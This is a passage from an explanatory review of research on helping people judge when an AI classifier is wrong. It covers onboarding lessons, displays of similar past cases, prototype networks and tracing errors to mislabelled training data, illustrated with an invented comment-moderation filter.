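| Share of questions left to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

Overall, the taught group did about as well as the untaught group. The taught group did better when they answered for themselves and worse when they left the answer to the AI, so they seem to have learned which cases they could answer better than the AI, but not which cases the AI could answer better.

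However, untaught workers saw the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, while taught workers did not. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that untaught workers saved effort by pressing the AI button whenever its answer matched their own. That would raise their score on the questions they left to the AI and leave them harder questions to answer themselves, so it could explain part of both differences. Seeing the answers may also have helped the untaught group overall, in which case the near-tie understates the benefit of teaching. The two taught groups took the same test, so their scores of 58.2 and 52.9 are easier to compare, but each has a 95% margin of error of 3.4 points.

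The rules that workers wrote show more directly what they had learned. The right lesson always named a topic on which the AI was good or bad. In the taught group, 25 of 50 workers found the right lessons, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Another 14 taught workers wrote about the type of question or chose a topic that was too broad or too narrow, such as "people" when the AI was good only on musicians. The remaining 11 wrote rules that the researchers couldn't understand.

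Workers who drew the right lessons scored 62.8 on the test, and those who didn't scored 53.5. The lessons may not explain this gap, because abler workers may both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. The taught group's average was almost the same as the untaught group's, as we would expect if the rules only separated strong workers from weak ones. Even workers who drew the right lessons often didn't follow them, and they scored only 53.4 on questions they left to the AI.

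### Ready-made lessons

Only half of the workers had found the right lesson, so in the follow-up study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) supplied the lessons in words. They first recorded how 25 people detected traffic lights in blurred photographs, with and without an AI's help. An algorithm then searched for kinds of photograph on which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each kind.

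Each lesson again began with one example and feedback. The learner then saw the description, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI, how accurate people and the AI each were on photographs of that kind, and a gallery of further examples. At the end, learners repeated the lessons whose example they had got wrong. Everyone in the study, taught or not, received a card with the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of photograph, so even the untaught group knew something about the AI's weaknesses.

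The researchers repeated the study with multiple-choice exam questions and the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. Each condition had about 50 participants.

| Accuracy in the 2023 study | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points. Participants who took the lessons used the AI's answer more often (26% of the time instead of 17%), but using it more often can't alone explain the gain, because someone who always accepted the AI's answer would have scored 79%. People must have become better at choosing when to accept it, or at spotting traffic lights.

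Other participants practised with feedback on examples from groups that Domino had found, without descriptions or galleries, and reached 80.4%. This was not significantly better than having no lessons, so Mozannar and colleagues infer that familiarity with the task doesn't explain their own result. But the gap between 82.6% and 80.4% is barely larger than its standard error of about 1.9 points, so practice with feedback may explain much of the gain.

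The lessons did not help participants with exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model was so much better than the participants that they gained little by overruling it. It also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and these explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty. Poor descriptions may also be a cause, since Stringham and colleagues found that the same description method often missed important features of known error groups.

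### Asking people to predict the errors

Stringham and colleagues also suspected that the study had measured the wrong thing. They reused its exam questions and its descriptions of GPT-3.5-turbo's strengths and weaknesses, but participants only said whether they would use the model for each question, would not use it or were uncertain. They didn't have to answer the questions themselves. Participants judged 20 questions, studied the descriptions, practised with feedback and then judged the same 20 questions again.

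Eighteen of the 20 participants improved. The average gain was large relative to the differences between people (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = 0.0009). Participants without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points on average, and the rest gained 11. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends because, in a pilot with six paid online workers, they trusted that only two had understood the task.

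The averages conceal large differences between subjects:

| Subject of question | Score before teaching | Score after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Matching no description | 0% | 63% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

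All but one of the named subjects that improved appeared in the descriptions. None of the subjects that got worse appeared, but some resembled subjects that did. According to one description, the model did well on questions related to sociology. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied this to moral scenarios, where they predicted failure 16 times before teaching and only three times afterwards. Participants may also have counted machine learning and statistics among the "questions related to math" on which the model tended to fail. Bansal and colleagues saw the same over-generalisation in their assembly-line game, and it can make people trust a model where they had been rightly suspicious.

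The study had no control group, and participants judged the same questions twice. Some people would probably have improved just by thinking about the questions again, although a rise from 13% to 87% is hard to explain that way. The scoring is a bigger problem, because an answer counted as correct if it agreed with the lessons. The study therefore measured how well people applied the lessons, which is not quite the same as how well they predicted the model's actual errors. Five questions matched no description, so the correct answer to them was "uncertain". If they were among the 20, the rise from 0% to 63% on those five alone would add about 16 points to the average score, as much as a typical participant gained in total. Knowing when a lesson doesn't apply is useful, but it doesn't tell people whether the model will be right.

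### Underuse after seeing errors

Someone who studies only error prototypes sees only the classifier's mistakes. The invented filter classifies 95.7% of comments correctly, but a moderator who forgot this after seeing ten mistakes in a row might start overruling it when it is right.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports something similar among 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. Between two rounds of ten reviews, most participants did an exercise in which they looked for faults in the AI's advice and in its highlighting of suspicious words, and got feedback after each review. The advice was wrong on half of the exercise's eight reviews, compared with a fifth of the reviews in the two rounds.

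After the exercise, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they switched 30% of the time, down from 38%. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 61% of the time, compared with 64% before. Acceptance of good advice fell most, from 43% to 29%, among people who saw the wrong advice at the start of the exercise. However, the differences between presentation orders were not statistically significant. Neither were the differences among all four groups, which included a control group that did the same eight reviews without feedback. The exercise clearly did not help, but it may not have caused the decline.

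Underusing a classifier does less harm when people are good at the task. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) report that people who encountered a system's weaknesses early underestimated it but made significantly fewer errors, because they relied more on themselves. With the hotel reviews, the AI was right 80% of the time and people using its help were right only 64% of the time, so they lost accuracy by relying on themselves.

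The number of errors people see also affects how much they think a tool is worth. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams made no significant difference. Participants were right to bid less after seeing more failures, because the demonstration was all they knew about the tool. A set of error prototypes contains a far higher proportion of failures than the classifier produces in normal use, so people who treat the set as representative will undervalue the classifier.

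### Measuring whether the teaching worked

Mozannar and colleagues measured *team accuracy*, the share of right answers that people give with the AI's help. Stringham and colleagues prefer error prediction, because a person may know that a model is likely to fail on a question and still be unable to answer it. Suppose moderators using the invented filter learn to judge for themselves every comment that quotes abuse. If they are wrong about 15% of the harmless ones, errors on these fall from 120 to 45. If they are wrong about 40%, errors stay at 120, and team accuracy on them doesn't improve even though the moderators have learned when the filter is likely to fail. The exam questions were similar, since people alone got barely half of them right.

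Team accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to the classifier's errors, such as practice at the task. Measuring it also takes many participants. With 50 people per group answering 20 questions each, as in the traffic-light study, a difference must reach nearly four percentage points to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would often miss a smaller benefit.

Error prediction has a different weakness, which is that people can score high on accuracy without anticipating any errors. Someone who expected the invented filter to be right every time would score 95.7%. It is better to report both the share of errors that people anticipated and the share of correct decisions that they doubted. For example, a moderator who doubted the filter on every harmless comment quoting abuse would anticipate 120 of the 270 false positives and needlessly doubt 180 of the 8,730 correct decisions.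 The two switching rates that He and colleagues used make a similar distinction, but they measure what people do with advice rather than what they predict.

Developers should first measure how well moderators predict the filter's errors on new comments, checking the predictions against the filter's actual decisions. If the predictions don't improve after the lessons, the lessons need rewriting. If they do improve, developers should then measure team accuracy to see whether the knowledge helps moderators. Both tests need a control group that spends the same time practising without the lessons. They also need some comments that resemble a type taught in the lessons but don't belong to it.

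### Pairing errors with similar successes

These studies suggest showing each error prototype alongside similar inputs that the classifier got right. This could correct the impression that the classifier always fails and help people see where a lesson stops applying. The evidence is indirect because neither study isolated the effect of such comparisons. In the 2022 trial, workers who saw contrasting examples were more likely to find the right lesson than those in the LIME group, but the two groups also studied different teaching examples. The 2023 galleries came with descriptions and recommendations.

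The right mix of errors and successes in a lesson depends on which decisions people will review. Moderators who check flagged comments need to compare wrong flags with correct ones. In the earlier example, the filter flagged 65 comments with medical terms, and 30 of those flags were wrong. A lesson with about as many correct flags as wrong ones would show moderators roughly how often such flags are wrong, as long as the website has the same mix of comments as the test set.

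One pair might be a wrongly flagged question about a urological symptom and a rightly flagged comment that uses a diagnosis as an insult. A third comment, "you make me sick", would show moderators a case the lesson doesn't cover. Moderators should judge each comment before they see the answer, as learners did in both teaching studies by Mozannar and colleagues. Before the first lesson, they should also learn how often the filter's flags are right overall, so that they don't base their first impression of it on its mistakes.

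The rule that goes with the examples should start from something moderators can notice while they work, such as "If a flagged comment names a symptom or a treatment, check whether anyone is being insulted before you hide it." Moderators can see from this when to slow down. If they were told only that the filter has a 75% false positive rate on medical terms, they would have to work out what to do about it. Cai and colleagues phrased their rule for pathologists similarly, starting from the pathologist's own doubt.

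Two or three such lessons are probably enough to begin with. For the invented filter's false positives, quoted abuse and medical terms are the obvious choices because both have a high error ratio and useful coverage. Some of the pathologists in Cai and colleagues' study bookmarked the summary of their training to look at again, and a link beside the moderation queue would make it easier for moderators to do the same.

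## Showing similar past cases beside a single prediction

Showing moderators the nearest labelled comments beside each decision means they don't have to remember a lesson they studied earlier at the right moment. But a classifier often goes wrong because an input resembles cases from the wrong class, so the most similar cases may seem to support the mistake.

### Retrieving the nearest cases

Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, built such a display for a network that sorts heartbeats from electrocardiograms into one normal and three abnormal classes. The retrieval has three steps:

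1. Run every training heartbeat through the network and store the 32 numbers that the last hidden layer computes.
2. Compute the same 32 numbers for the new heartbeat.
3. Rank the stored heartbeats by their Euclidean distance from the new one, and show the nearest 50 with their labels.

The prediction is the most common label among the 50 neighbours. A prediction of "normal" has much firmer support if 45 of them are normal than if only 25 are. The order matters too, because ten neighbours with a different label are a stronger warning if they are the nearest ten than if they are last on the list.

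The display draws the neighbours' curves on top of one another, so they form a single clean line if the neighbours are consistent and a blur if they aren't. If the neighbours look unlike the new heartbeat, the training data may contain few heartbeats like it, or the network may not have learned the features that matter.

The same method works for comments. Suppose the invented filter flags a comment in which a user reports a threat she received, and these are the five nearest labelled comments:

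| Nearest labelled comments (invented) | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. Quotes a threat to report it | Harmless |
| 2. Threatens another user | Abusive |
| 3. Quotes an insult to condemn it | Harmless |
| 4. Threatens another user | Abusive |
| 5. Repeats a threat approvingly | Abusive |

Three of the five labels support the flag, but the split is a reason to read the comment carefully, especially as the nearest case is harmless. If the labelled data had contained hardly any quoted threats, all five neighbours might have been real threats. The labels would then give the moderator no reason to doubt the flag, and the moderator would have to notice that the neighbours are threats while the flagged comment only reports one.

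Labels can also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the classifier. The people who labelled the heartbeats could see the beats before and after each one, but the network could not, so some nearly identical curves have different labels. Comments labelled by people who had read the whole thread would have the same problem.

Suresh and colleagues tested the display on 11 physicians and three medical students. Each participant judged 12 heartbeats with the nearest cases shown and 12 with the parts of the curve most important to the prediction highlighted. In each set of 12, four predictions were wrong. With the nearest cases, participants agreed with 70% of the right predictions and 48% of the wrong ones. With highlighting, they agreed with 64% of the right ones and 73% of the wrong ones. When they did not agree, they often wanted more information about the patient rather than rejecting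 the prediction.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from only 56 judgements of wrong predictions per display. The study also had no condition that showed the prediction alone, so part of the difference may be due to the highlighting making judgements worse. Seven participants using the highlighting leaned towards the right class at first, then found reasons to accept the network's wrong answer.

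### How similar cases make errors look more correct

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) compared showing people relevant examples with showing them unrelated ones. They showed 349 people a network's classifications of handwritten digits and asked them to rate their agreement that each was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half of the conditions included the three most similar training images with their labels. The other half included three unrelated digits with labels, so that the screens looked alike.

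In the first experiment, with 165 people, the average rating of wrong classifications was 1.82 with similar cases and 1.62 with unrelated ones. In the second, with 184 people, the averages were 1.40 and 1.24. Both differences were statistically significant. The examples made no significant difference to ratings of correct classifications, which were already close to 5.

These shifts are small, and on average people still disagreed with the wrong classifications. Everyone in the study could read digits, so they could judge the classifications by sight as well as by the examples. The examples had no effect on trust in the system as a whole, which depended on how many errors people saw. Trust was markedly higher at an error rate of 3% than at 30% or 60%.

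The shift probably occurred because an example can explain a mistake without justifying it. In one case, the network classified a 6 as a 0, and the nearest training images were zeros that looked like sixes. These images help explain the network's answer, but they aren't evidence that the new digit is a 0. Ford and colleagues suggest that people rated such errors higher because the examples showed the network working consistently from misleading data.

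The danger is greater when a display includes only cases from the predicted class. In the invented example, such a display would drop the two harmless comments and show only the three abusive neighbours, so a moderator would see unanimous support for the flag instead of a split.

### Unfamiliar digits

People who can't judge an input for themselves have to rely more on the examples. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers ordinary digits and digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Each participant saw 21 classifications per script, each shown with the three nearest training cases. Nine of the 21 were wrong. Participants had seen an average image of each digit beforehand.

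The average rating of wrong classifications rose from 2.15 for ordinary digits to 3.15 for Kannada digits, just above the midpoint of the scale. Among the errors that participants didn't rate at the midpoint, they identified 77% with ordinary digits but 43% with Kannada ones. They spent about 15 seconds on each error in both scripts, so they didn't compensate by looking longer. Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar script. However, everyone saw examples, so the study can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

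*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* proposes a different way to choose the examples. The method first builds a typical image of each digit from the median value of every pixel. It then finds the regions that matter most for recognising that digit, and shows the three training images of the predicted class that differ least from the typical image in those regions. The ranking formula doesn't include distance to the new input, so the selected images are more like what *EUCA* calls typical examples than similar ones.

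This makes sense for errors, because when the network mistakes one digit for another, the difference is hardest to see beside the digit's nearest neighbours in the predicted class and easier to see beside typical members of that class. In a test with 98 people and 36 Kannada digits, half of them misclassified, people rated errors 2.49 on average with feature-guided examples and 2.83 with ordinary nearest neighbours. They rated correct classifications almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. People with feature-guided examples also judged more classifications correctly (70% compared with 65%) and took 13 seconds per digit instead of 16. Since this study had no group without examples either, the typical examples may have helped people or only misled them less than the nearest neighbours did.

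### Marking the parts that match

Another way to help people judge a resemblance is to mark where the classifier found it. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tried this with photographs of 200 bird species. The classifier retrieves the 50 training images nearest to the input, then re-ranks them by how closely each image's five best-matching patches agree with those in the input. It predicts the most common label among the top 20. Users see up to five neighbours of the predicted species, with the matching patches outlined.

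About 60 people tested each display. Each person judged only whether the predicted species was correct, for 30 predictions. The researchers drew equal numbers of right and wrong predictions for the test. Before each question, everyone saw six sample photographs of the predicted species, so even the group without neighbours had some examples to compare.

| Bird photographs | Wrong predictions rejected | Right predictions accepted | All judgements correct |
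|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 41% | 90% | 65.5% |
| Plain neighbours | 33% | 96% | 64.8% |
| Neighbours with matching patches outlined | 53% | 86% | 69.7% |

People seem to have become more accepting of every prediction when they saw plain neighbours, and more sceptical when they saw outlined patches. The three groups judged different classifiers and photographs, which may explain part of this difference. A further group saw the patch-matching classifier's neighbours without the outlines, which allows a cleaner comparison. They judged 65.7% of predictions correctly, so the outlines probably helped. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the outlines sometimes showed matches on uninformative background, which gave people a reason to doubt the prediction.

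For photographs of everyday objects, however, the outlines made no significant difference. People who saw no neighbours did best, judging 81.6% correctly, compared with 75.8% for those who saw plain neighbours. Most people can recognise everyday objects unaided, so comparisons had less room to help them and could still mislead them.

Whether greater scepticism helps also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Half the predictions in the test were wrong, but in normal use the bird classifiers are right about 85% of the time. If people accepted and rejected predictions at the rates in the table, they would be right 87% of the time with plain neighbours, 83% with no neighbours and 81% with outlined patches. Accepting every prediction would give 85%. By the same arithmetic, people do better with outlined patches than with plain neighbours only when more than about a third of the predictions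 are wrong. People might behave differently if errors were rarer, but a display that gives the best results in a test with 50% errors could easily give worse results than the alternatives in practice.

Outlining the matching region can also make an error look more correct. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) showed 163 people photographs that a network had misclassified, each beside one similar training image, with or without the matching region outlined. In one of two sets of photographs, the outline raised the average correctness rating of ambiguous errors from 2.83 to 3.04 on a five-point scale. One such error was a pie decorated with lemons, which the network labelled "lemon". Kenny and colleagues consider the higher rating reasonable because the picture does contain lemon. The evidence is thin, because the test was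 one-tailed and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

### Networks that classify by prototypes

Prototype networks need no separate retrieval step, because they classify an input by its similarity to learned prototypes. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, survey 53 papers on networks whose prototypes represent parts of an input, such as a beak or a wing. The best known is ProtoPNet, introduced in 2019. It divides an image into a grid of patches, computes an embedding for each patch and compares it with every prototype. The score for class c is

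score(c) = Σₖ wₖ(c) × (highest similarity between any patch and prototype k),

where the weights wₖ(c) are positive. If a picture matches a beak prototype with similarity 0.9 and weight 2, and a wing prototype with similarity 0.5 and weight 1, its score is 2.3. During training, the method replaces each prototype's embedding with that of the nearest patch from a training image, so that people have a real picture to look at.

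Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether prototypes help people predict what a classifier will do. They built prototype networks for short film reviews and for records of people's incomes, using whole examples as prototypes. Each explanation showed the class score, the nearest prototype and up to six features that contributed to the match. The participants were undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The tests contained equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so that people could not succeed by working out the true answer and assuming the network would give it.

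In one test, people studied 16 examples and then predicted the network's outputs for new inputs, without looking back at the examples. Their accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower when prototypes were added to the examples, with a margin of error of 9.6 points. In another test, people saw an input and the network's output, and predicted whether a slightly edited version of the input would get the same output. Adding an explanation of the original output improved their accuracy by 9.5 points, with a margin of error of 8.6 points.

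The contrast fits the idea that a prototype is most useful beside the case it explains. But Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation on both tests, and only this one of the ten results was statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The result also concerns the effect of small edits rather than the recognition of errors. For example, a moderator might learn that deleting a swear word would remove a flag and still not know whether the flag was right.

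#### When the network's similarity is not ours

A prototype network's explanation is accurate in that the displayed similarities determine the score, but people can't see which features the network compared. Elhadri and colleagues point out that a rectangular patch often contains several things. They also report that HIVE, a 2022 study of how people interpret visual explanations, found a clear gap between human judgements of similarity and those of such networks. In one of its examples, a network gave similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.99 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person.

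Baniecki and Biecek (2025) show in *Birds look like cars* that a network can remain accurate even when its prototypes are unrelated to its classes. They took three networks trained to recognise 200 bird species, replaced the bird prototypes with pieces of car photographs, and trained the networks further. The most accurate network then classified 85.7% of test images correctly, compared with 87.2% for its counterpart with bird prototypes. The smallest network fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one explanation, the strongest evidence for a species was the resemblance between the bird's eye and a car's headlight.

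Baniecki and Biecek deliberately manipulated these networks, with full access to them, so the result doesn't show that ordinary prototype networks work this way. But it does show that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes mean what they appear to mean. They also altered networks for medical images so that the displayed prototypes hid the real reason for a changed diagnosis. They warn of confirmation bias, because someone looking for a resemblance between two small patches will usually find one. The car prototypes are obviously wrong, but a misleading bird prototype would look normal.

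Most of this research concerns images. Elhadri and colleagues' survey includes 42 papers about images and two about text. Text prototypes have at least one similar weakness. In an example from Hase and Bansal, the nearest prototype to a positive review of a "bittersweet film" was another positive review, but the explanation marked no important words, so readers couldn't tell what the two reviews had in common.

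### Choosing what to display

The safest starting point is to retrieve the nearest cases regardless of label and show how many have each label. The heartbeat display did this, whereas the plain neighbours in the bird study all came from the predicted species. No experiment described here compared the two approaches directly, so the main reason to include cases with other labels is that leaving them out removes a warning that the prediction may be wrong. People who don't know the subject well should also see a few typical members of the predicted class beside the nearest cases. Marking the matching words or regions is also worth trying, if users understand that a match explains the prediction but doesn't confirm it.

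For the invented filter, the cases should come from the held-out set, and the display should include the filter's decisions on them. Suppose nine of the 20 flagged comments nearest to a new one were harmless. The moderator could see "9 of the 20 most similar flags were wrong", followed by one wrongly flagged comment and one rightly flagged comment. The 45% error rate is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of 26% to 66%, and it means little if the 20 comments aren't really similar to the new one. But it helps the moderator judge how often the filter is right about comments like this one.

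The best display may differ between websites that use the same filter. About a quarter of the filter's flags are wrong on the invented test set, but nearly four in five are wrong on the live site, where abuse is rarer. If moderators reacted as the bird study's participants did, outlined matches would do worse than plain neighbours on the test set and better on the live site. Results from bird photographs are weak evidence about comments, so the platform should test its displays on a set of comments where flags are wrong as often as on the live site.

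Moderators' opinions of the displays are a poor substitute for such a test. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people gave higher ratings to the explanations that helped them predict outputs. The feature-guided examples improved people's judgements of Kannada digits, but people didn't find them any more helpful. In Ford and Keane's study, people missed far more errors on Kannada digits than on ordinary ones, yet they rated the examples beside the Kannada errors as slightly more helpful (3.71 compared with 3.49).

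## Using error prototypes to correct the data and the model

Warnings and displays help people work around a classifier's errors but don't stop it from making them. Developers can also use an error prototype to find and repair the cause of similar errors, though the prototype alone doesn't reveal that cause. The invented filter may have flagged a question about a urological symptom because its training data included too few harmless medical comments, because annotators had labelled such comments as abusive, or because it treats the names of body parts as insults. Collecting more medical comments would help in the first case, but could make the filter worse if the same annotators kept mislabelling them.

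### Five questions about each prototype

Developers can work through the questions below in order, starting with the easiest to answer. It is best to look at ten or twenty similar errors along with the prototype, since any single error may have its own cause.

| Question | Sign that the answer is yes | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Is the prototype's own label wrong? | People who reread the comment without seeing its label agree on the other class | Correct the label and choose another prototype |
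| Is the class definition unclear? | Careful annotators disagree because they read the policy differently | Write a clearer rule and relabel the comments it affects |
| Are similar training comments missing or mislabelled? | The training set has few similar comments, or many with the wrong label | Collect more of them, or relabel them |
| Does the filter use a misleading cue? | Changing only the cue changes the decision | Reweight the training data, or remove the cue and retrain |
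| Does the comment lack the information needed? | People can't judge it without the rest of the thread either | Give the filter more context, or send such comments to a person |

More than one answer can be yes. For example, if nearly all the training comments that mention body parts are insults, that gap in the data will itself create a misleading cue.

Wrong labels can also result from an unclear definition. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023), Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues grouped each class's training images by the internal features that drove a network's predictions, and picked a prototype for each group. In ImageNet, a large photo dataset, some prototypes showed tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car", probably because the names are similar. Correcting those labels would not stop annotators from repeating the mistake, so such classes also need better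 descriptions. A moderation policy that bans threats is similarly unclear if it doesn't mention quoted threats.

### Tracing an error to its training examples

*Training-data attribution* links a classifier's output to the training examples that influenced it. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give the usual definition. The influence of a training example z on a test example x is

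τ(z, x) = (loss on x after training without z) − (loss on x after training with z).

A positive value means that z helped the classifier with x, and a negative value means that z pushed it towards the error. Calculating the value exactly would require retraining the classifier once for every training example, so practical methods estimate it.

Kabra, Robie and Branson, in *Understanding Classifier Errors by Examining Influential Neighbors*, ask how the prediction for x would change if a training example had the opposite label. To estimate this quickly, they train many classifiers on random subsets of the data. If these classifiers nearly always agree about two inputs, changing the label of one would strongly affect the prediction for the other. With 11,407 training examples, preparation took 22 seconds, and comparing an error with 1,000 examples took two more. The pattern of influence suggests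 what went wrong:

- If the most influential examples have wrong or inconsistent labels, those labels probably caused the error.
- If no example has much influence, the training data probably contains nothing similar.
- If many correctly labelled examples of both classes have a strong influence, the classifier probably lacks a feature that would separate them.

A simpler approach is to look at the nearest training examples in the classifier's embedding. These may not be the examples that influenced the decision, but Su, Li and Lease, in *Wrapper Boxes*, guaranteed that they were by replacing the classifier's final step with a vote among them. They tested this on language models trained to detect toxic statements. Accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to one percentage point, but recall fell by nearly six points with one of the three models, which would be a serious loss for an abuse filter.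 The neighbours also explain only the new classifier, since the original may have reached the same answer in another way.

Su and colleagues then removed neighbours until each decision changed, which took a median of 211 of the roughly 6,900 training examples. Two methods based on estimated influence found a set whose removal changed the decision for only about 27% of the statements. These figures cover all test statements, and errors may be easier to reverse than correct decisions. Even so, they suggest that correcting one or two suspicious labels will often not be enough.

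#### Wrong labels that the model has memorised

A network trained for long enough memorises its wrong labels, which makes them harder to find. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, show this with a set of photographs, 39% of which had wrong labels. After two passes through the training data, 45% of the photographs had a different label from most of their ten nearest neighbours. After 40 passes, only 9% did, because the network had moved the mislabelled photographs towards the classes named by their labels. Developers who look for mislabelled neighbours should therefore use an early version of the model if they have kept one.

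Another common test looks for training examples with high *self-influence*, meaning that training on an example has an unusually large effect on the model's loss on that same example. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that randomly mislabelled examples stand out because their labels fit neither the correct examples nor each other. Like confident learning, this test can therefore miss systematic mistakes, such as hundreds of quoted threats that annotators labelled as abusive.

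Li and colleagues' own method works on the trained model. It calculates how the network's weights would have to change to fit an example's label better, and keeps the pattern of the change but not its size. It then gives the example the label of the class that this pattern most resembles, and flags the example if it fits better under the new label than under the old one. On images, the method scored a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one about 95% of the time (guessing would give 50%), but on text it did so only 72% of the time. In one image dataset, it found 28% of the wrong labels that named a closely related class, compared with 54% of the others. Many labels on abusive comments are wrong for similarly subtle reasons, so rereading the training comments nearest to a prototype is still worthwhile.

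#### What developers want from attribution

Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed ten people who work with machine learning and then surveyed 31 model developers. None of the interviewees had heard of training-data attribution. The users among them had little interest in training data, while the developers often blamed it for errors.

The survey showed developers a mock debugging tool, once for a bird classifier and once for credit scoring. They could choose to see from one to ten training examples for an error, and chose ten in 64% of the responses. Nobody chose one, although most attribution research concerns the effect of single examples. They disagreed about whether the tool should show the effect of removing examples (38%), giving them more weight (39%) or changing their labels (23%). Their written answers suggest that this preference depended on what they suspected had caused the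 error. Many suspected missing data, which a list of influential existing examples can't show directly.

Developers also wanted to know how a change would affect the rest of the model, and some wanted the tool to group similar errors, which error prototypes already do. To address the other requests, developers of the invented filter could take several similar errors, look at the ten training comments nearest to each, and note how far away they are. Large distances would suggest a gap in the training data.

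### Misleading cues and missing information

A cue that appears in many errors may not have caused them. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) tests a suspected cue by shifting an image's embedding slightly towards a description of the cue and checking whether the predicted class's score rises. In one example, a network classified a jay as a little blue heron. Shifting the embedding towards "wetland habitat" raised the heron score, while shifting it towards "bird in motion" slightly lowered it. Most of the training images of little blue herons showed wetlands, which supports the diagnosis that the wetland cue contributed to the error.

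With comments, developers can do a more direct test by editing the text and running the filter again. If replacing "urologist" with "dentist" lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.20, the score depends heavily on the original word. The edit must leave the true class unchanged, and developers should try it on several comments before concluding that the word causes the errors.

If no edit explains the error, the input may be hard to classify. Testing other models on the same group can help show this. Chen and colleagues compared the worst-performing tenth of groups across models. Four object detectors had 86% of these groups in common on average, while three bear classifiers had 31%. They conclude that the detection errors probably came from the difficulty of the task and the classification errors from the data. However, models trained on the same data can make the same errors because of gaps in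 that data. Four sizes of one model for estimating body posture had 73% of their worst groups in common, and their shared training data could explain this just as well as task difficulty could.

For sarcastic abuse, the missing information may be in the post that the comment replies to, so giving the filter that post could help. If people still can't agree on the label after reading it, more training data is unlikely to solve the problem, and human review is the safer choice. Review is practical when the filter's errors are easy to find. In the earlier example, checking all 65 flagged comments with medical terms would catch 30 false positives. Sarcastic abuse that the filter misses is much harder to send to a reviewer, because nobody knows which unflagged comments are sarcastic.

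### Relabelling and retraining

In *X-WAD*, Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin (2026) traced a large group of false negatives to wrong training labels and fixed the problem. They trained two language models on normal web requests and flagged any request to which a model assigned too low a probability. The models missed 24.0% and 14.8% of attacks, and changing the training settings barely helped.

Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin then coloured each part of the missed requests by its probability. Both models had rated obvious attack strings, such as a command to print a server's password file, as ordinary text. The same strings appeared in many training requests labelled normal. They estimate that about 13.8% of the whole dataset was mislabelled. They relabelled every normal request that contained one of the strings and retrained the models, which then missed 3.0% and 2.1% of attacks.

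Relabelling could account for part of the drop in miss rates, because it added attacks to the test set and most of them were easy to catch. If every relabelled request changed from harmless to attack, it added about 125,000 attacks to the original 383,000. But even if every remaining miss were one of the original attacks, the miss rates on those would be only about 4.0% and 2.8%, so the models did improve. The test is less informative about attacks with other strings, because the strings used for the repair came from misses in the same test set. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin also checked only some of the new labels by hand, so they may have relabelled some harmless requests as attacks.

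When relabelling is too expensive, developers can delete the suspicious examples. Li and colleagues did this in 22 image experiments and raised accuracy in all of them, by 11.5 percentage points on average. Deleting the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points. Much of the average gain came from datasets with 60% random wrong labels, where accuracy rose by 28 to 47 points. The other experiments gained roughly 4 to 8 points on average, and many of their datasets still had far more wrong labels than a carefully labelled set of comments would.

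### Collecting examples of a weak group

Chen and colleagues took a bear classifier that did badly on white teddy bears sitting down, and trained it further on 20 new images of them. They then compared its accuracy before and after:

| Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Other error groups sharing one of these features | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Error groups sharing neither feature | 82.9% | 79.1% |

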